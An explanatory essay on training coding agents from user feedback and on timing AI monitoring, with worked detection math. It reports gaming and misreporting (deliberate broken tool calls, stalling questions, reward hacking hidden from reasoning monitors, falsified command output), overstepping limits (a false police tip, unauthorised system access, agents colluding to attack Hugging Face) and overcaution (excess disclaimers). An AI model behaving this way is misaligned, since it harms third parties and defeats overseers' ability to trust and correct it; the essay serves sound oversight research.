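Treating every interruption as a negative label would penalize the agent even when the user stopped it because it had helped enough, or because they had changed their mind in a way it could not have foreseen. Even the largest group of interruptions includes some caused by the agent's mistakes and others caused by facts the user had forgotten to mention. The user's next message usually shows which was the cause, so it is a better source of labels than the interruption itself.

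Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions let the person weigh in before a decision is made, when corrections are easy, but only if the model recognises that there is something to decide. The billing agent would have had to recognise that changing the test was something to ask its user about.

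People supervise agents less closely on harder tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of agents' actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex tasks. Claude judged only 0.8% of all actions to be irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, most actions can be reviewed later, and a tool could prompt people only about the few that can't. People might also read the prompts more carefully if there were fewer of them.

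### Training on accepted suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described two systems that learn from what its users do. The simpler one, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept with a single key. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the basic idea is a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

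$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when $p$ is lower. The developers don't have to tell it how to estimate $p$. The real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of a suggestion.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. That is useful, but it is not the same as writing better code. A correct suggestion also earns the same reward as one that only looks correct for the second it takes to press a key. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes another system that computes an immediate reward from whether users accept or reject a suggestion, so the same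 limitation applies there.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learns from slower and richer responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of its work with users, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before releasing the next version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the current model. In a comparison with the previous version, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. It also responded 10.3% faster, which may partly explain why users were less dissatisfied.

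### Two ways to avoid a bad rating

Composer also found two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests an agent writes to read a file or run a command. The developers at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail.

Training never rewarded the broken calls, but it made the alternatives less likely. Suppose the agent faces a hard task and can either attempt it, which usually ends in a penalty, or write a broken call, which is dropped from the training data. Each penalty lowers the probability of attempting the task. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of a broken call rises even though the model never trains on one. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. Discarding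 the attempts that people interrupt could cause the same problem.

Composer's second trick was to ask questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some of these questions were presumably useful, which made the habit harder to recognise than a broken call. Nothing in the reward pushed Composer back towards editing, and the share of responses with an edit would have kept falling steeply if the developers hadn't noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

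Neither of Cursor's systems penalized the model for doing nothing. This was deliberate for Tab, because nobody had asked for a suggestion and it was often best not to make one. Composer's users had asked for work, so the model could exploit the lack of a penalty by not doing it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with, since people with work to do will complain about an agent that cheats, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. This is convincing for the two tricks they describe, which left users without the code they had requested. It is less convincing for the billing agent, whose user sees a passing test, accepts the change and doesn't complain because they haven't noticed the fault. The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, as the developers themselves put it.

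### Acceptance, merging and bugs found months later

Later responses contain more information about whether the code works, but each can be earned in the wrong way.

| Response used as a reward | Usual delay | What it encourages | How poor work could earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user accepts the edit | Seconds to minutes | Code that looks right | A subtle mistake in familiar-looking code |
| The edit stays in the code | Hours | Code the user doesn't have to redo | An edit in a file that nobody opens again |
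| The team merges the change | Hours to days | Passing tests and following the team's conventions | Weakened tests, or a change too large to read closely |
| Nobody removes the change | Days to weeks | Avoiding obvious breakage | Errors that leave no message |
| Nobody finds a bug in it | Months | Handling rare cases correctly | Code that few people use |

In the comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified, reviewers raised code improvements twice as often as defects. This suggests that a model rewarded for getting its code merged would mostly learn to write tidy code, since it could avoid more objections that way than by writing correct code. Tidy code is worth having and is easier to check, but a reviewer may also wrongly assume that it was written carefully.

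How long developers wait can decide which kind of work earns more. Suppose an agent can write a quick repair, which teams merge 90% of the time, or a thorough one, which touches more files and gets merged 80% of the time. A serious bug remains in 20% of the quick repairs and 5% of the thorough ones. The agent earns 1 if the team merges its repair and nobody has found a bug by the time the developers collect the labels. If one bug in ten has come to light after a week, the quick repair earns

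$$0.9\times(1-0.2\times0.1)=0.88$$

and the thorough one $0.8\times(1-0.05\times0.1)=0.80$. If eight in ten have come to light after six months, the quick repair earns $0.9\times(1-0.2\times0.8)=0.756$ and the thorough one $0.8\times(1-0.05\times0.8)=0.768$. The same agent, doing the same work for the same reviewers, would learn to be quick from the first set of labels and thorough from the second.

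Late labels bring back the credit assignment problem on a larger scale. When a program fails after six months, dozens of people and agents may have changed it. A developer could assign blame automatically with a rule like the one Rahman and colleagues used, counting a change as faulty if the next pull request to touch the same file fixes a bug. But more than half of the files in their data would then get a negative label, including many where the bug predated the change. An agent trained this way could improve its score by avoiding files that people often repair, which are probably where users most need help.

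The model will also have changed by then, since one new version every five hours adds up to nearly 900 versions in six months. Developers can still use the old cases to train a reward model to predict whether a code change will later cause trouble, then use it to score the current agent's work within minutes. They can also check which of users' immediate responses predicted later outcomes. If edits that users accepted at once needed as many repairs as edits they had hesitated over, quick acceptance would be weak evidence that code is correct.

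## Which timing brings misbehaviour to light

Developers check agents for misbehaviour to prevent harm, to discover what kinds occur, and to train the misbehaviour away. A check can prevent harm only if it comes before an action takes effect. Discovery often works better afterwards, when someone can search thousands or millions of finished records. Training misbehaviour away works best before reward has reinforced it many times, but a check that feeds into the reward can also teach a model to hide what it does.

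### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account. The company had set it to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out filling in forms.

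Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable. Little damage resulted because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

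Anyone who read the log could see that the tip was false, because a language model can't have seen anyone near a murder scene. But nobody could unsend the tip in September. A reviewer who saw the text before the model submitted it could have stopped it without knowing how the task would end.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Others included running commands on outside servers and accessing data offered only for a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Switching off access prevents further harm of this kind even if nobody is watching.

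### How many episodes someone has to check

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share $p$ of its episodes, or attempts at a task, and a reviewer recognises a case with probability $d$. Each episode the reviewer checks then has a probability $dp$ of leading to a detection. If the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one detection in $n$ episodes is

$$P(\text{detection})=1-(1-dp)^n$$

For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs about $3/(dp)$ episodes when $dp$ is small.

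Frequent misbehaviour is easy to discover. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had Claude Mythos 5 retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a reviewer who recognised every case would have a 90% chance of finding at least one by reviewing ten runs.

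Other misbehaviour is so rare that no person could expect to come across it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of automated monitoring of past work. The model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. At those limits, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one workaround, and about 1.5 million for the same chance of seeing clear dishonesty. These rates count only detected cases, so they estimate $dp$ instead of $p$. If the monitor missed half of the cases, the true rates would be twice as high.

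The table compares a careful live observer, who watches 20 episodes and recognises 80% of cases, with a cruder search of old records that covers 100,000 episodes and recognises 30%.

| How often the agent misbehaves | Live observer finds a case | Later search finds a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 5 | 97% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 26% |
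| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 3% |

The search does better because it covers 5,000 times as many episodes, which easily outweighs its lower recognition rate. But a large $n$ doesn't help if $d$ is zero, as it may be for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought to look for. For example, any number of billing agents could weaken their tests without alerting a monitor that only looks for deleted files.

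A system's users can draw attention to such gaps. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) describes a method in which reasoning models examine how users respond to an AI to detect when it did something wrong and work out what. This can reveal problems that developers didn't anticipate, but only after someone has run into them. It also depends on users noticing the problems, and the billing program's customers may never check a few cents.

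### How much harm comes first

A search can be almost certain to find misbehaviour but still find it too late for the people affected. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a day and misbehaves in one of every 1,000, or ten times a day. The table shows how many cases, on average, have taken effect by the time someone discovers the problem.

| Check | Recognises | Harmful cases before discovery | Share of all cases it can stop |
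|---|---|---|---|
| People watch 1% of tasks live | 80% | 124 | 0.8% |
| A program checks every action live | 30% | 2 | 30% |
| A program searches all records every night | 30% | 10 | None |
| A program searches all records once, after 72 days | 30% | 720 | None |

The nightly search finds the problem much sooner than the people watching live, because they see so few of the cases. Coverage and frequency therefore matter more for discovery than whether the check is live. But the nightly search can't stop any of the first day's cases, so if one of them were a catastrophe, it would be discovered that evening, too late to prevent the harm.

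A live check of every action interrupts good work whenever it raises a false alarm. If the live program also flags 1% of harmless tasks, it stops about 100 good tasks a day to stop three bad ones, and its users will soon want to switch it off. The same 100 false alarms in a nightly search take a reviewer a day to work through but don't interrupt anybody. Developers can therefore set a later search to flag tasks far more readily than a live check, which raises the search's $d$.

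Stopping an agent also cuts its record short, so developers can't tell whether it would have gone further or stopped by itself. They can partly get around this by restarting from the same point in a simulation, where the model can't damage a real system, and letting it continue many times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes rerunning the company's models with deliberate changes to the environment to find out why they had acted as they did.

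### Searching 481 million records

In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out a set of records that also turned out to involve internet access. The company came across these in August while collecting records for outside investigators, and found a fourth incident from January. A better reviewer would not have caught this incident in July, because the search didn't include its record.

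Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records. Claude reviewed these in a second scan and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

The first scan flagged almost 2% of the records, so a live check built on the same signs would have interrupted millions of harmless tasks. The scan was useful for choosing which records to read later, because it cut that work by 98%. However, the later reading covered only the flagged records, so it could not catch anything the scan had missed.

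Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show how many the scans would miss. Scans that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the scans, so they may have been easier to find than unfamiliar kinds.

### What only the combined records revealed

Sometimes the misbehaviour is spread over so many episodes that it can't be understood from any single record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in the records of about 1,300 agents.

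A person who watched one agent live would have seen it exchange messages its developers had not authorised, but the investigators could later trace the whole sequence. One agent decided its task had no legitimate solution and posted the first message on 8 July. More than 50 others joined within a few hours. About 1,200 eventually took part in the exchange, which was mostly about cheating on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

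The investigators also used the agents' written reasoning in the records to work out why the agents had joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive or tamper with it. Some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A company that knew only about the break-in might have concluded that the agents wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake, and tried to fix the wrong problem.

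Retrospective review depends on true and complete records. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command. The investigators saw only examples that were tests and easy to spot, and no successful change to the main source of the transcripts. Still, a later reviewer needs records that the agent can't alter, which matters less to someone who watches events as they happen.

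The investigation was limited almost entirely to 7–13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been exchanging messages this way in training since May. So the reconstruction shows how the attack developed, but not how early someone could have caught it. The investigators also relied heavily on language models because there was so much to read. Automated reviewers have a $d$ well below 1 too, and METR's report mentions one analysis that did not explicitly state that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

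### Combining live checks with later ones

Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but otherwise it generally just had programs review a sample of the records afterwards. In August 2026 it described a new check for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. The live check targets a few dangerous actions that Anthropic can describe in advance, while the after-the-fact monitoring can cover a wider range of behaviour.

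OpenAI combines several kinds of check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of monitoring, followed by a response from people:

- Activation probes, which look for warning signs in the numbers inside the model's network.
- A language model that reviews the agent's work.
- An agent that investigates suspicious cases.
- A further automated investigation.

The layers are meant to alert people in time to intervene before an incident escalates. Separately, OpenAI audits its internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, so old records help improve the live checks. The company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

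Layers save work, but a case has to get through all of them to reach a person. If each of four layers passes on 90% of the real cases that reach it, people will hear about only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the real cases. It helps if the first layer flags even weak signs of misbehaviour, since later layers can throw out its false alarms but can't recover the cases it missed.

Human reviewers can also miss problems at the last stage. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use for too long. This resembles the habit of approving nearly every permission prompt, although the reviewers were not under pressure to let a waiting agent continue.

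Some misbehaviour becomes visible only when a monitor looks at many steps together. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. In the billing example, a monitor that can still see the failed test from step 2 when it reaches step 10 could notice, before anybody merges the change, that the agent never fixed the rounding.

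### When a detection lowers the reward

The obvious way to train away misbehaviour is to penalise every case a monitor detects. Suppose honest work on a difficult programming task passes the tests 40% of the time, and passing earns 1 point. Cheating always passes, but a monitor reads the model's written reasoning and catches 90% of the cheats mentioned there. Caught cheats earn nothing, so a model that mentions its cheating earns 0.1 points on average, compared with 0.4 for honest work.

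But if the monitor catches only 10% of the cheats that the model doesn't mention, those cheats earn 0.9 points on average. Training reinforces whatever earns most, so it favours silent cheating over both alternatives. This can happen without any planning by the model, as long as it occasionally cheats without mentioning it, because those attempts usually keep their reward.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a stronger reasoning model that was learning to program. For two kinds of cheating that had become widespread in training, the monitor caught 95% of cases when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. Someone who reads the full log later therefore has an advantage over someone who checks only the finished code, provided the reasoning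 is informative.

The researchers then included the monitor's verdict on the model's reasoning in the reward. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. After more training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning, so the monitor lost most of its value. A developer who looked only at the number of detections would have thought the training had worked.

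Google came across a similar case by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
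|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Somebody counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. When the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty in a comparable run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the explanation that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The 126 is a rough figure, because the features of the solutions are only an indirect sign of hacking.

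Such accidents may not be unusual. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had mistakenly rewarded or penalised written reasoning, and traced this to several software faults. A later reviewer would need to know which models were affected, because their reasoning is weaker evidence that they behaved well.

Developers can still act on what a monitor finds without using it in the reward. They can repair the task so cheating no longer works, or return to a version of the model that had not yet learned to cheat. In February 2026, Anthropic did both with Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned one, and to add too many disclaimers because they earned it a higher reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from the earlier version.

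Choosing which version of a model to keep also favours models that look good to the monitor, but far more weakly than a penalty on every attempt does. A few such choices carry little information about what the monitor can detect, while a penalty adds more at every training step. Developers who use one monitor in the reward can keep a second out of it. If the first then flags fewer cases and the second doesn't, the model has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the first.

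### Auditing a finished model

An auditor can raise $p$ instead of $n$ by choosing situations where the model is more likely to misbehave, though the right situations can be hard to guess. If a model misbehaves in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations but in one in ten on a particular topic, the auditor has a 0.2% chance of seeing the misbehaviour in 20 ordinary conversations and an 88% chance in 20 conversations on that topic.

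In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether auditors could do this. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Part of the training used invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. The model then put chocolate into unsuitable recipes and also exploited biases that the documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit.

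Four teams had three days to find out what objective the model had learned. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Between them, they searched the data, tested the model's behaviour and examined patterns inside its network. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that a slow review after training can uncover something that isn't obvious from ordinary use. It also suggests that information matters as much as time, since all the teams had the same three days. But only one team was in the restricted condition, so differences in skill or luck could explain part of the result. The auditors also knew there was something to find, whereas a reviewer of a normal model wouldn't know that.

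An audit of this kind comes late relative to training, but it can still come before the model's release, early enough to prevent harm to users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise treats adversarial auditing as a third method, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use.

### What late discovery costs

Developers have reason to catch reward hacking early, because Anthropic's researchers found that it can spread beyond the tasks in which a model learned it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew to be vulnerable.

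The researchers defined the onset of reward hacking as the point where the model successfully cheated in more than 2% of the episodes in a training step. At about that point, its behaviour also got worse on all six tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, although training had not rewarded these. In one test, the researchers asked the model to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In a comparison run that penalised the hacking, the scores for misbehaviour did not rise.

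The threshold lets us estimate how much checking is needed to discover cheating early. When a model cheats in 2% of episodes, a reviewer who recognises every case needs to check about 150 episodes from that step for a 95% chance of finding one. To catch the problem at 0.2%, well before the spread, they need about 1,500. An automated monitor could easily check that many, but a person would find even 150 tedious. Both numbers double if the reviewer recognises only half the cases.

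After later RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled those prompts but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This partial repair makes the problem harder to discover than no repair would, because the model now passes the easiest tests.

When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting, it continued to cheat, but other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The model apparently no longer learned to treat cheating as part of a general pattern of bad behaviour. Developers have to add this instruction before or during training, so it doesn't help if they discover the hacking afterwards.

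Anthropic got a similar result in August 2026 with a larger collection of faulty tasks. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The version from before this training and several released models did nothing as severe. Anthropic chose the environments because they were faulty, so the experiment shows what could happen if nobody checked the tasks, not what normal training produces.

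Developers can check training tasks before there is any behaviour to review. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for a month, flagged more than 10% of them for faults that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned those to use only after repairs. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, the company had noticed the tendency to hack only late in training. A developer who finds a faulty test after training may have to retrain the model and check everything else it learned, as well as fix the test.
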